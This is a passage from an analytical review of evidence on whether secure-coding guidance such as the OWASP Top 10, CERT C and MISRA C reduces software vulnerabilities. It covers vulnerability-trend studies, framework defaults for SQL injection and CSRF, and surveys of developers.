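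Comparing types of vulnerability could have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Broken access control, misconfiguration and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another user's browser, made up 88 per cent of the valid reports. The checklist has 23 items on access control alone. If vulnerabilities covered by the checklist became rarer and others did not, its content would probably explain the drop. Šmarjov left that analysis to later research. He also matched reports to projects largely by hand. He interviewed 11 project leaders to check the method, but acknowledged that errors could remain.

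He also summarises a smaller study, *OWASP Top 10 – Do Startups Care?* (2018), in which Sohoel, Jaatun and Boyd interviewed five Norwegian start-ups and then attacked their applications to look for the Top 10 vulnerabilities. All five had at least heard of the Top 10, and those that knew it best had fewer vulnerabilities. The researchers tested every application themselves, so the result does not depend on how much attention outsiders had paid to each one. But five companies are too few to support much of a conclusion. If two of them knew the list best, there would be a one in ten chance that the same two had the fewest vulnerabilities by luck alone. A start-up with an experienced security engineer would also probably know the list and write safer code, whether or not the list helped.

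### Why well-run software can have more reported vulnerabilities

A much larger comparison had the opposite result. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) used Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation. Scorecard inspects a project's public code repository, scores security practices from 0 to 10, and combines the scores into a weighted average. The practices include code review, regular maintenance and published instructions for reporting vulnerabilities. Most of the scores depend on evidence that a program can detect, rather than on someone ticking boxes on a form.

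The researchers studied 2,422 packages, which are reusable pieces of software, from the main public collections for JavaScript and Python. They compared each package's score with the number of vulnerabilities listed for it in two public databases. Each extra point in the score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The association was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the score explained only 4 per cent of the variation in reported vulnerabilities.

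It would be odd if code review and regular maintenance produced vulnerabilities. Reporting bias is a more likely explanation, and an invented example shows how it can reverse a comparison:

| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard score | 7 | 3 |
| Vulnerabilities in the code | 4 | 10 |
| Share that people have found and reported | 75% | 10% |
| Recorded vulnerabilities | 3 | 1 |

Package A is popular, so many people examine it. Package B has two and a half times as many vulnerabilities, but hardly anyone looks for them. A researcher who sees only the top and bottom rows would calculate

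(3 − 1) / (7 − 3) = 0.5 more vulnerabilities per point

which is the slope in the real data, even though the package with the higher score is much safer. The reversal happens whenever the difference in attention outweighs the difference in security. Here the share found is 7.5 times as high for A, while the number of vulnerabilities is only 2.5 times as high for B.

The real packages were popular, with an average of 427 other packages using them directly and 72 million downloads. Zahan and colleagues suggest popularity as an explanation but did not control for it. One of the Scorecard checks makes the problem worse, because projects score higher if they tell outsiders how to report vulnerabilities, and they may well receive more reports as a result. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) found that only about 3 per cent of packages in the two collections had a policy for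 reporting vulnerabilities, so those that did were already unusual.

The choice of packages also hid some of the possible benefit. The sample included only the 2,422 packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, about one in 400 of those with a score. Suppose good practices cut the share of packages with a vulnerability from 40 to 20 per cent, and each affected package has exactly one. The practices would prevent half of all vulnerabilities. But if the sample included only affected packages, those with and without good practices would both average one vulnerability, and the practices would seem useless. Šmarjov avoided this problem in his main comparison by also counting projects without any report.

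The order of events is also uncertain, because Scorecard at the time looked at activity from the previous 90 days, while the databases contained vulnerabilities from earlier years. A project may have earned its good score by tightening its procedures in response to an embarrassing vulnerability. Some marks also meant little. A repository with no automated workflows, even an empty one, could score the full 10 on the check for dangerous workflows.

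The researchers also trained four statistical models to predict the number of vulnerabilities from the individual practices. They identified maintenance, code review, protection of the main code branch and a security policy as the most important predictors, and recommended them for reducing vulnerabilities. That recommendation doesn't follow from the models, because a practice can be an important predictor when it is associated with more reported vulnerabilities, as the overall score was. The best model explained only 12 per cent of the variation, and one did worse than guessing the average.

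### Scanning for vulnerable components

Researchers can avoid reporting bias by examining every project with the same instrument. *Software Composition Analysis and Supply Chain Security in Apache Projects* (Nocera, Vegas and colleagues, 2025) did this for OWASP Dependency-Check, a free tool that compares a project's third-party components with a public database of known vulnerabilities. Using components with known vulnerabilities was an entry in the 2017 OWASP Top 10, and the tool helps developers act on it. Unlike a checklist, the tool can repeat its check automatically whenever someone builds the software, once a team has set it up.

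The researchers looked at Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts widely used open-source software. Of 298 active projects, 39 had adopted Dependency-Check. The researchers counted the known vulnerabilities in each adopter's components just before adoption and again 264 days later, and did the same for projects without the tool over periods of equal length. They used another scanner, Trivy, for the counts so that adopters would not benefit from having already fixed what Dependency-Check could detect. They left out vulnerabilities that were not yet public on the date of each count. They then kept only the projects most alike in age and number of components, 18 adopters and 80 others.

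The number of known vulnerabilities fell by an average of 3.4 in projects that adopted the tool and rose by an average of 0.75 in the others. Nocera and colleagues concluded that the tool caused a small but statistically significant reduction (p = 0.036).

But the adopters varied much more than the other projects, with a standard deviation of 17.2 compared with 2.0. These figures would arise if one adopter had shed 72 vulnerabilities while the other 17 gained about 0.7 each, almost the same as the projects without the tool. The published averages don't show whether this happened, but the team put its data online, so others can check. The significance test also assumed that both groups were equally variable. Without that assumption, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 12.7 fewer vulnerabilities with the tool to 4.4 more, and the result is no longer significant.

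The study also attributes to the tool an average increase of 0.11 low-severity vulnerabilities per adopter, or two across all 18 projects. An increase this small hardly needs explaining, though the researchers suggest that developers may have chosen to leave minor problems alone.

Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. A team often installs a scanner because it has decided to clean up its components, and it might have updated them without the scanner. Still, the design suits the question better than a comparison at a single point in time, because it shows what each project looked like before adoption. With several hundred adopters, it could give a fairly precise answer.

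### Coding rules and the faults they are meant to prevent

Researchers can look for the effect of a coding standard line by line. If a rule is useful, code that violates it should contain more faults than other code. Boogerd and Moonen tested this for MISRA C, the competitor of SEI CERT C. MISRA C began as a standard for safe software in cars, and other industries later adopted it. Their tests covered all kinds of faults, most of which an attacker could not exploit.

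*Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) examined the software for a small device that lets phones receive television. The chip company NXP had written about 91,000 lines of C for it without following any coding standard, so the violations were still there to study. Boogerd and Moonen used a tool to find violations of the 2004 edition of MISRA C, then traced each one through the project's history to see whether a developer later changed that line to repair a fault. Such repairs touched 17 per cent of all lines, so a line picked at random had a 17 per cent chance of being one of them.

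The code violated 72 of the standard's 141 rules. The researchers found that violations of nine rules identified faulty lines significantly better than chance, and that violations of 29 rules never coincided with a repair.

Even nine is probably too many. Four of these rules had only two violations each, one of which was on a line that a developer later repaired. Two lines picked at random would include at least one repaired line with a probability of

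1 − 0.83² ≈ 0.31

so this would happen by luck almost a third of the time. That leaves five rules at most. With 72 rules to test, three or four would pass a 5 per cent test even if none of them had anything to do with faults.

Boogerd and Moonen also argued that obeying a rule can make software worse, because any edit may break working code. They cited a study by Adams in which 15 per cent of repairs introduced a new fault. If a program has 100 violations of a rule and five of them mark real faults, a developer who rewrites all 100 lines removes at most five faults and, at Adams's rate, introduces 15. By this standard, following 61 of the 72 rules would have done more harm than good in the television software.

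The argument applies to cleaning up old code, since a developer who follows a rule from the start has no working line to break. Adams's figure also comes from repairing faults, which is often harder than adding a pair of brackets to satisfy a style rule. Boogerd and Moonen counted every violation that survived to the end of the project as a false alarm, although some may have marked faults that nobody had found yet. SEI CERT's priority formula partly allows for the risk of breaking working code in its score for remediation cost.

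*The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) describes how MISRA C divides its guidelines into mandatory, required and advisory ones. An organisation can depart from a required guideline if it documents the reason, and since 2016 it has been able to set aside advisory guidelines for older code not written with the standard in mind. A company that used these options would avoid many of the risky edits.

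The researchers repeated the analysis on a larger NXP project, a component for television sets with about 40 releases. *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) reports that 10 of 88 rules consistently predicted the location of faults. Only one of the ten had also predicted faults in the earlier project, although both projects came from the same company and developers moved between them. About 30 per cent of the lines contained a violation, and a single rule accounted for 83 per cent of all violations, so a developer who worked through the tool's warnings in order would have spent most of the time on that rule.

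Three of the ten rules concerned conversions between types of number, which can silently change a value. The project's architect had already linked such conversions to known faults, and the team was trying to correct them. In his experience the other rules on the list mattered less. Boogerd and Moonen recommend starting with a few rules that suit the project and adding others as they prove useful. *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) develops this idea by using a project's past faults to choose rules and decide which violations to fix first.

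This advice is sensible for a company with years of detailed records. A new project has no such records, so its developers would have to guess which rules will matter. The small overlap between the two NXP projects suggests that copying another team's selection would not help much.

Other evidence on coding rules is no more encouraging. According to Boogerd and Moonen, Basalaj compared 18 projects and found that 12 types of warning from a commercial C++ checker were associated with more faults. The checker had nearly 900 warning types, so 12 such associations could easily arise by chance. Hatton, an early advocate of restricting C to its safer features, judged both the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C "too noisy to be of any real use".

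### The missing evidence for CERT C

Neither NXP project followed CERT C, and Boogerd and Moonen did not test its rules. By Bagnara's unofficial count, MISRA C covers 80 of the 99 rules in the 2016 edition of CERT C. Of the rest, 14 concern features of a newer version of the language and five have no counterpart. There are two problems with using this count to apply the MISRA results to CERT C. Bagnara's company sells tools for checking code against such standards and, more importantly, the count refers to the 2012 edition of MISRA C with security additions from 2016, while the NXP studies used the 2004 edition.

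Two rules can also cover the same danger without finding the same mistakes. For 21 of the 80 rules, MISRA C covers the danger by prohibiting a whole language feature. For example, it prohibits the standard input and output functions, including `fprintf`. A program that follows this rule can't contain the format string mistake with `fprintf`, but even harmless uses of the function violate the MISRA rule, while the CERT rule allows them. The MISRA rule could therefore be a poor guide to faulty lines even if the CERT rule were an excellent one.

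The comparisons described here provide no evidence on whether programs that follow CERT C have fewer vulnerabilities than similar programs that don't. A conformance audit by the Software Engineering Institute could measure how often a program breaks the rules, which would be better evidence that a developer followed them than the developer's word. To link violations to security, someone would still have to check whether they are unusually common in the lines that developers later change to fix vulnerabilities.

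## Whether the listed flaws became rarer over time

If voluntary guidance works on a large scale, the flaws it describes should become rarer in released software. Two research teams looked for such a decline in web applications after the first years of awareness campaigns, and their findings seem to contradict each other. Both teams focused on cross-site scripting and on SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a program's database queries.

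### More flawed applications, less flawed code

In *Have things changed now?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012) counted 5,413 reports of cross-site scripting and 4,825 of SQL injection in the US National Vulnerability Database for 1998 to 2009. Reports of both rose steeply from 2004 to 2006, and there were about as many in 2009 as in 2006. They had expected a decline once developers adopted the available defences.

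To test whether developers had fixed the easy flaws and attackers had moved on to harder ones, the researchers examined published attack strings for 2,632 vulnerabilities. They looked for tricks that get an attack past a filter, such as odd capital letters or encoded characters. Most of the strings contained none, and the researchers concluded that developers usually hadn't checked the input at all, despite the efforts of OWASP and similar organisations. This test is weaker than it sounds, because some reports contain only a placeholder such as `[XSS]` where the attack code would go, and the researchers' program would apparently count those as attacks without such tricks.

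The number of reports stayed high mainly because more applications had flaws, usually with one reported flaw each. SQL injection also shifted towards less popular applications, defined as those without a Wikipedia article, but cross-site scripting did not.

Flaws can also go unreported for years. In the ten open-source applications with the most reports of cross-site scripting, 39 per cent of these flaws had been present since the first version, and they were discovered an average of 4.33 years after release. If a list had changed how developers wrote code in 2007, much of the improvement would have appeared in reports only after the study ended.

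For *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security* (2011), Doyle and Walden scanned weekly copies of 14 popular applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia, from June 2006 to June 2010. They used the same commercial tool on every copy, which avoids reporting bias. The tool found 28.12 flaws per thousand lines at the start and 19.96 at the end, a fall of 29 per cent. Without the two most flawed projects, the figure fell from 11.12 to 8.43. In the two applications where they checked the tool's findings, about 18 per cent were false alarms.

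Both results can be true because the amount of code grew so much:

change in number of flaws = change in code × change in density ≈ 1.73 × 0.71 ≈ 1.23

The 14 applications therefore had 23 per cent more flaws in 2010 than in 2006, although they had fewer per thousand lines of code. Meanwhile, new applications, many of them obscure, added to the reports that Scholte and colleagues counted. The decline of SQL injection in the 14 popular applications is also consistent with the vulnerability database, which showed it moving to less popular ones.

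Results differed widely between projects, with flaw density falling in eight and rising in six. WordPress removed about a thousand flaws in early 2007 but gained new ones as it grew, whereas the webmail program SquirrelMail kept removing flaws throughout the four years. Doyle and Walden also scored each project on the security resources it published, including advice on secure coding. Projects with high scores improved more between 2006 and 2008, but over the full four years the link was weak and not statistically significant.

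The number of cross-site scripting flaws rose by several thousand, many of them introduced when two projects adapted their software for other languages. Doyle and Walden took this as evidence against their prediction that the density of such flaws would fall. But the amount of code also grew by 73 per cent, so the density could have fallen even though the number rose.

### Later scans and rankings

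OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the current edition of the Top 10, draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. Most of the named contributors, including Veracode, Semgrep and Contrast Security, sell security products or testing, so they benefit if customers think flaws are common. The applications are also unlikely to be typical, since many belong to companies that already pay for testing.

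Injection, a category that now includes cross-site scripting, ranked first in OWASP's ranking in 2013 and 2017 and ranks fifth in 2025. The drop doesn't show how much rarer injection flaws became, because the ranking also depends on how easy flaws are to exploit, how much damage they do and how other categories change. The underlying data are also hard to compare, because OWASP analysed about 30 types of flaw in 2017, almost 400 in 2021 and 589 in 2025.

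Even the percentages within one edition are easy to misread. OWASP states that on average 3.73 per cent of applications had at least one of the 40 types of flaw under broken access control. The blog post *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (rprescottstearns, 2026) gives the share as 100 per cent, but also quotes a maximum rate of 20.15 per cent and an average of 3.74 per cent. The 3.73 per cent is therefore probably an average over the individual types, and the share of applications with at least one of the 40 is probably higher. The 100 per cent seems to come from a different column, which records how many applications testers checked for a given type.

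Veracode has published results from its own scans since 2010, one of the longest series of this kind. In its 2025 report on the state of software security, 52 per cent of applications had no flaw from the OWASP Top 10, up from 32 per cent five years earlier. This is the most encouraging figure for the lists, but Veracode sells the scans and has an interest in showing that its customers improve. Its customers also change over time, and those who stay receive reports of the specific flaws they need to fix. The improvement could come from the scanning, with the list used only to label the results.

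Public vulnerability records look much less encouraging. MITRE, a US non-profit, ranks the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses in its CWE catalogue by how often they appear in recent records and how severe the resulting vulnerabilities are. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) lists cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and cross-site request forgery third.

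The raw numbers also rose. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), records of cross-site scripting increased by more than 3,000 in a year and those of SQL injection by almost 1,000. But the total number of records has grown too. The 2025 ranking uses 39,080 records from a single year, almost exactly as many as Scholte and colleagues had for 1998 to 2009 (39,081). The share of records in which the publisher names the type of weakness also rose from 53 to 67 per cent in one year, so some of the apparent increase is due to better labelling.

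The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a narrower measure, a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5 per cent of the catalogue's entries involve types of weakness that have been in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames this more on the culture of software companies than on technical difficulty. The figure shows that familiar flaws still do a lot of harm, but it does not show whether they are becoming rarer, because the Top 25 would still have 25 entries even if every kind of flaw declined.

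### Cross-site request forgery

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) works because browsers have traditionally attached a site's login cookie to every request sent to that site. If a customer who is logged in to a bank opens a malicious page, the page can make the browser send the bank a payment order. The browser adds the cookie, so the bank accepts the order as the customer's. A common defence is for the bank to put a secret random token in its forms and reject any order without it. The malicious page can't read the token, so it can't include it in the forged order.

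Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) joined the OWASP Top 10 in 2007 and fell from fifth to eighth place in 2013. SecurityWeek's *No Exit* quotes OWASP as explaining that the flaw had been on the list for six years, and that organisations and framework developers had "focused on it enough to significantly reduce" it. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Release Notes* then marked it as dropped. Infosec Institute's *OWASP top 10 application security risks* quotes OWASP's reason, which was that many frameworks include defences and testers found the flaw in only 5 per cent of applications.

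Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django, wrote in a 2018 blog post, *6th August 2018*, that "defaults really do matter." But Ryan Barnett, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, told Dark Reading in *New OWASP Top 10 List Includes Three New Web Vulns* that many developers did not use web frameworks' protections or applied them incorrectly.

A later study of the frameworks supports Barnett's doubts. In *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino examined 44 popular frameworks in 2021. Only 11 had CSRF protection on by default. Another 17 included it but required developers to enable it, and 16, among them the widely used Express and Flask, had no built-in protection. The researchers also found problems in the protections, including three critical vulnerabilities. Thirty-nine frameworks had a defence, either built in or from an outside library, but the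 documentation for 16 of them did not name or describe it.

These counts weight every framework equally, so they could understate the protection of a typical application if the most popular frameworks have the best defaults. They also leave out Ruby, although Ruby on Rails was one of the early frameworks to protect new applications by default, in December 2007. Browser defaults came too late to explain OWASP's decisions. Chrome began withholding cookies by default from many requests triggered by other sites only in 2020, three years after CSRF left the Top 10.

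CSRF plausibly became less common in applications built with well-protected frameworks. The 5 per cent figure would be better evidence of a fall if a comparable figure existed for 2007. Since then the flaw has returned to OWASP's ranking as part of the broken access control category. CSRF records rose from 1,301 to 1,750 between MITRE's last two rankings, although the flaw's share of the weaknesses in the Top 25 fell from 6.57 to 6.18 per cent. None of the CSRF records in the 2025 ranking appeared in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

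### SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. SecurityWeek takes its example of a dangerous query from the OWASP Top 10. In shortened form, the program builds the query by gluing a customer number from the web request into a piece of text:

```java
String query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE custID='" + id + "'";
```

If a visitor sends `' or '1'='1` instead of a number, the database receives

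```sql
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE custID='' or '1'='1'
```

Since one always equals one, the condition is true for every row, and the visitor gets all the accounts. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the value separately:

```java
PreparedStatement query = connection.prepareStatement(
    "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE custID = ?");
query.setString(1, id);
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the value. The database treats anything put there as a customer number, so the attack string only makes it search for a customer with that string as their number. The CERT rule on format strings is based on the same principle.

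Parameterised queries are a short, reliable fix for SQL injection, and Java had them in 1997, six years before the first OWASP Top 10. Many frameworks now generate parameterised queries themselves. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by NVISO, a security firm that tests applications, says that a developer almost has to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection. OWASP's current edition also describes the flaw as infrequent, though serious when it occurs.

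Yet it came second in MITRE's latest ranking. Both findings can be true, because companies that pay for tests probably use modern frameworks more often than the people who write the many small programs in public records. Scholte and colleagues saw the first signs of this difference before 2010.

The flaw persists partly because the dangerous version passes every test that uses ordinary customer numbers, and nothing in the language prevents it. Parameters also can't replace table or column names, so a developer who lets visitors choose how to sort a list may go back to building the query by joining pieces of text. Learning materials have been another weak point. SecurityWeek found that MySQL, a popular database, had no security warning on its documentation page for `SELECT`, apart from users' comments. None of the top five search results for "mysql select" had one either. OWASP's advice was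 free and thorough, but a beginner looking up how to write a query would not have come across it.

### Memory errors in C and C++

C lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, or keep using memory after releasing it. Attackers can often use such mistakes to take control of the machine. Coding rules have addressed them since at least 1998, when the first edition of MISRA C appeared. The first edition of CERT C followed in 2008.

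Memory errors remain common. In MITRE's 2025 ranking, out-of-bounds writes came fifth, use of memory after release seventh and out-of-bounds reads eighth. Out-of-bounds writes had been second the year before, but some of the apparent decline is probably due to a change in MITRE's counting method. MITRE used to count narrow types of weakness under broader ones, and it now ranks three kinds of buffer overflow separately, at 11, 14 and 16.

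CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had 39 entries in total for these six types of memory error and 11 for the top three weaknesses in the ranking, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and CSRF. The 39 may include some double counting because a vulnerability can have more than one label, but memory errors matter more to attackers than you would expect from their ranks.

Google had much more success with Android, its operating system for phones. Around 2019 it began to favour memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin for new code. These languages normally either reject memory errors when the programmer builds the software or stop the program before it can misuse memory. By Google's count, memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24 per cent in 2024 and less than 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to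 85 in 2022, so the drop in their share was not simply due to an increase in other flaws.

Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. Vulnerabilities are most common in recent code, because people gradually find and fix those in older code. If the new code has almost no memory errors, the total declines as the old code ages.

Google was assessing its own policy, and it improved its testing and other defences in the same years. But it also compared the languages directly, reporting in 2025 that memory errors were about a thousand times rarer per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. Some of that gap may exist because researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code, but it is far larger than any effect of guidance in the experiments and project comparisons. The figures don't measure how well Android's C programmers followed CERT C or any similar standard,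 so they aren't proof that the rules failed. They are evidence that memory errors could become much rarer once programmers no longer had to avoid each mistake themselves.

### Did the lists lead to the defaults?

Defenders of the lists can accept all of this and still give the lists credit. Framework authors read security guidance too, and one author who turns on a protection by default can protect thousands of applications whose developers have never heard of OWASP. If this is how lists mainly work, experiments on individual developers would miss most of the benefit.

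The argument that the Top 10 made flaws rarer is weakest for SQL injection and memory errors, because parameterised queries and memory-safe languages both existed before the first edition. The list might still have persuaded framework authors to make parameterised queries the normal way to query a database, or companies to pay for a change of language.

CSRF is a better case because it joined the list in the same year that Rails turned on its CSRF protection. But the timing doesn't show whether one influenced the other. Security researchers had discussed the attack before 2007, and OWASP's volunteers and the Rails developers may both have been responding to them. A design discussion or release note where a framework's developers cite the list as a reason would be much better evidence. OWASP's 2013 statement is weaker because it only records what OWASP believed about its own influence.

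There is documentary evidence of a weaker, indirect influence. Likaj and colleagues say they studied CSRF partly because it ranked among the top ten web threats, and they used OWASP's advice, along with academic papers and vulnerability records, to decide which attacks to check for. They then reported critical vulnerabilities to the developers of the CakePHP, Vert.x-Web and Play frameworks. OWASP's work therefore contributed to finding these flaws, but the ranking may not have prompted the study, since researchers often cite a well-known list to justify a topic they have already chosen.

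The same study suggests that the list probably didn't strongly influence framework developers. Fourteen years after CSRF was added to the list, 17 of the 28 frameworks with built-in CSRF protection still left it disabled by default. When the researchers reported other risks, framework developers disagreed about whether they or application developers should handle them. Some also had reason to be cautious, because turning on a protection can break existing applications.

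Defaults also can't solve every listed problem. Broken access control was second on the original list in 2003 and is first in 2025. A framework can automatically add a secret token to every form, but the developer has to specify which employees should see which customers' invoices. To make flaws of this kind rarer, a list has to influence the people who build the application.

### Comparing listed and unlisted flaws

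A trend alone can't show how much effect the lists had, because much else changed at the same time. Developers adopted new frameworks and languages, companies bought scanners and started bug bounties, and browsers became stricter. Any of these changes may have made a listed flaw rarer, and a flaw that became more common might have increased even faster without the list.

OWASP also chooses flaws partly because testers find a lot of them. A flaw listed when it is more common than usual will often become rarer afterwards, even if the list has no effect.

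A comparison with flaws that weren't on the list would help, since scanners, training and better languages might reduce those too. Doyle and Walden published the numbers needed for a rough version. Each year they counted all the flaws in the 14 applications and, separately, those that belonged to the 2010 edition of the OWASP Top 10. Dividing by the amount of code gives the number of flaws per thousand lines:

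| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the Top 10 | 21.5 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 18.0 | 14.7 |
| Other flaws | 6.6 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

The data can't show whether listed flaws declined faster than others, because the result depends on the starting year. From 2006 to 2010, listed flaws fell by 32 per cent and the others by 20 per cent, which suggests a modest benefit from the list. From 2007 to 2010, however, listed flaws fell by 8 per cent and the others by 17 per cent, and from 2008 to 2010 both fell by about 30 per cent. These swings are partly due to two projects in which thousands of flaws could appear or disappear within a week.

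Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. The 2010 edition wasn't available to developers for most of the period, although several of its entries had appeared in earlier editions. A developer who learned about injection from OWASP may also have become more careful about everything else, which would make the comparison understate the list's effect. But the most famous flaws attract the most research and the best tools, so they might have declined faster than others even without a list.

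CSRF's removal from the list in 2017 offers another possible test. If being listed keeps developers' attention on a flaw, CSRF should have become more common after 2017 relative to the flaws that stayed. A researcher would need scans of the same kinds of applications from before and after the removal, and could use data only up to 2020, when Chrome changed how it handles cookies.

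## What developers say about why they use or ignore security guidance

The main evidence on why individual developers followed or ignored a security list comes from surveys and interviews, in which researchers asked them directly. Trends in vulnerabilities can't explain those choices.

### From hearing of a list to using one

*Measuring Secure Coding Practice and Culture* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2023) describes a survey that received 1,100 responses, 962 of them valid, and closed at the end of January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2025) analyses the answers of the 863 developers who worked in organisations with more than one person. About 68 per cent of them had at least vaguely heard of OWASP.

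Far fewer could name a secure coding standard that their workplace used. Of the 863, 594 answered that question, and each could give more than one answer.

| Secure coding standard at work | What it is | Share of the 594 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.8% |
| Not applicable | | 23.7% |
| PCI DSS | Security standard of the payment-card industry | 11.4% |
| FIPS 140-2 | US government standard for encryption modules | 6.1% |
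| Common Criteria | International standard for evaluating the security of IT products | 5.1% |
| US-CERT's Top 10 Secure Coding Practices | Short list of general advice | 4.7% |
| Microsoft SDL | Microsoft's process for developing secure software | 3.9% |
| MISRA | Coding rules for C and C++ | 1.2% |

The standard people named most often, PCI DSS, is mandatory for companies that handle payment cards. More than twice as many people named it as named US-CERT's free list. The MISRA figure is probably too low, because the researchers forgot to offer it as an option and seven people typed it in themselves.

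The table has no entry for the OWASP Top 10 or OWASP's checklists, so it doesn't show how many people use them. The options did include SAMM, an OWASP model for assessing an organisation's whole security programme, but nobody chose it. Of the 863 people, 269 skipped the question, so the share working with no standard could be anywhere from 32 per cent, if all 269 used one, to 63 per cent, if none did.

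Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021) found lower awareness when they surveyed 194 industrial developers from March to September 2020 for *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* Of the 83 who mainly wrote C or C++, 29 per cent knew the SEI CERT standard and 39 per cent knew MISRA. Of the 75 who mainly wrote Java or Python, 40 per cent knew OWASP's guidance. Knowing a standard is more demanding than having heard of the organisation behind it, which may explain much of the gap between 40 and 68 per cent. If the sample is typical, about 70 per cent of the developers SEI CERT C is meant for don't know it and so can't decide whether to follow it.

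### How far to trust the answers

People who volunteer for a long survey about secure coding are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues are. Ryan's team told potential participants that they didn't need to know anything about security, but that can't fully remove this bias.

Two surveys by Gasiba's team show how much the choice of participants can matter. *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 59 developers at three companies, all attending a three-day workshop on secure coding. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that following the guidelines was important for their products, they averaged 4.0. The 194 developers in the later survey averaged 2.4 on a nearly identical statement. The two groups also differed in other ways, but a survey at a security workshop will tend to reach people who take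 security seriously.

Paying participants can also attract people who aren't developers. In *Think secure from the beginning*, Assal and Chiasson (2019) surveyed 123 developers in Canada and the United States, some of them recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. When Danilova's team recruited 129 people through Qualtrics for a different study, 96 failed simple programming tests. Assal and Chiasson removed 17 of their original 140 responses for poor quality, but the checks they list didn't include a programming test, so some of their participants may not have been developers.

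Even real developers can make their work sound better than it is. Ryan and colleagues cite a study in which Weir's team surveyed 335 Android developers, downloaded an app by each of them and scanned it for three kinds of security problem. The apps of developers who claimed to use security techniques were no more secure than the others. Developers with access to security experts even had more cryptographic flaws in their apps. Weir's team suspected that scanning errors had distorted the results, as had apps without encryption, which can't contain encryption mistakes. Still, the study doesn't show that reported practice is a good guide to code security.

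People's explanations of their own behaviour can be even less reliable, as the student password experiment suggested. The reasons developers give are more credible when experiments or other kinds of study support them.

On that test, the best-supported reason developers neglect guidance is that nobody asks for security. Lack of time and money comes next, followed by lack of knowledge, guidance that is too long or vague, and a shortage of tools that check the code. These reasons are ordered by strength of evidence, so one near the end could still have a large effect.

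### Nobody asks for it

Gasiba's team asked developers who did not use secure coding guidelines to explain why in their own words, and the answers contained about 40 reasons. The most common, with 12 mentions, was that the guidelines were not required. Nine people said their company focused on products rather than security, and four mentioned limited knowledge. Among developers who did use guidelines, the most common reason was that security was a requirement. Five cited compliance checks, and four said the guidelines made code resistant to attack.

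Interview findings are similar. For *DASP*, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies in mid-2021. They sorted the answers using a model from behavioural science in which people do something only if they have the capability (knowledge and skill), the opportunity (including time, tools and the example of colleagues) and the motivation (including habits and emotions as well as deliberate plans). To act on a checklist item, a developer has to understand it, have time for it, and want to do it more than other waiting tasks.

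The researchers identified 33 influences on whether developers adopt security practices. Twenty-seven of the 28 interviewees talked about whether their organisation promoted or required security. An engineer at a video game company said that "making it work" mattered more there than "doing it securely". The counts partly reflect what the interviewers asked. For example, all 28 interviewees talked about whether other people adopted security practices, which was a topic in the interview script.

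In the survey by Ryan and colleagues, developers who described a stronger security culture at work also reported more security practices. The researchers measured practice by asking about 12 common activities, such as testing software for weaknesses and tracking defects, and culture by asking about topics such as the team's priorities and support from the employer. The correlation was 0.63, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Some of that correlation is probably artificial, because the same person answered both sets of questions and both sets asked about security tools. Culture correlated more weakly with developers' interest in secure coding (0.28), their knowledge (0.36) and their enjoyment of it (0.18).

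Company size had almost no association with these attitudes. The paper's abstract reports the same for security practice, but its table shows that practice correlated with the size of the organisation (0.28) and the number of developers (0.32). Larger employers apparently get their developers to do more about security without making them more interested in it, as one would expect if much of the work is done because someone requires it.

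By contrast, when Assal and Chiasson's participants rated 21 possible reasons for caring about security, the top six were internal, such as understanding the consequences of insecure code or caring about users. Mandatory practices ranked 13th and financial rewards last. Among 29 possible reasons for neglecting security, the lack of an employer mandate ranked 21st.

This is the best survey evidence against the idea that developers need to be asked to work on security. But nearly three-quarters of the participants worked for companies with at least 250 employees, and many of those companies may already have required security, so their developers couldn't cite the lack of a requirement as a reason for neglecting it. The most common reason for neglect was that the team had no formal plan or process for security, which also suggests that the organisation matters. Caring about users is also a more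 attractive motive to report than obeying a manager. The password experiments are better evidence on this point because they recorded what people did, and a simple request made a large difference.

### Too little time and money

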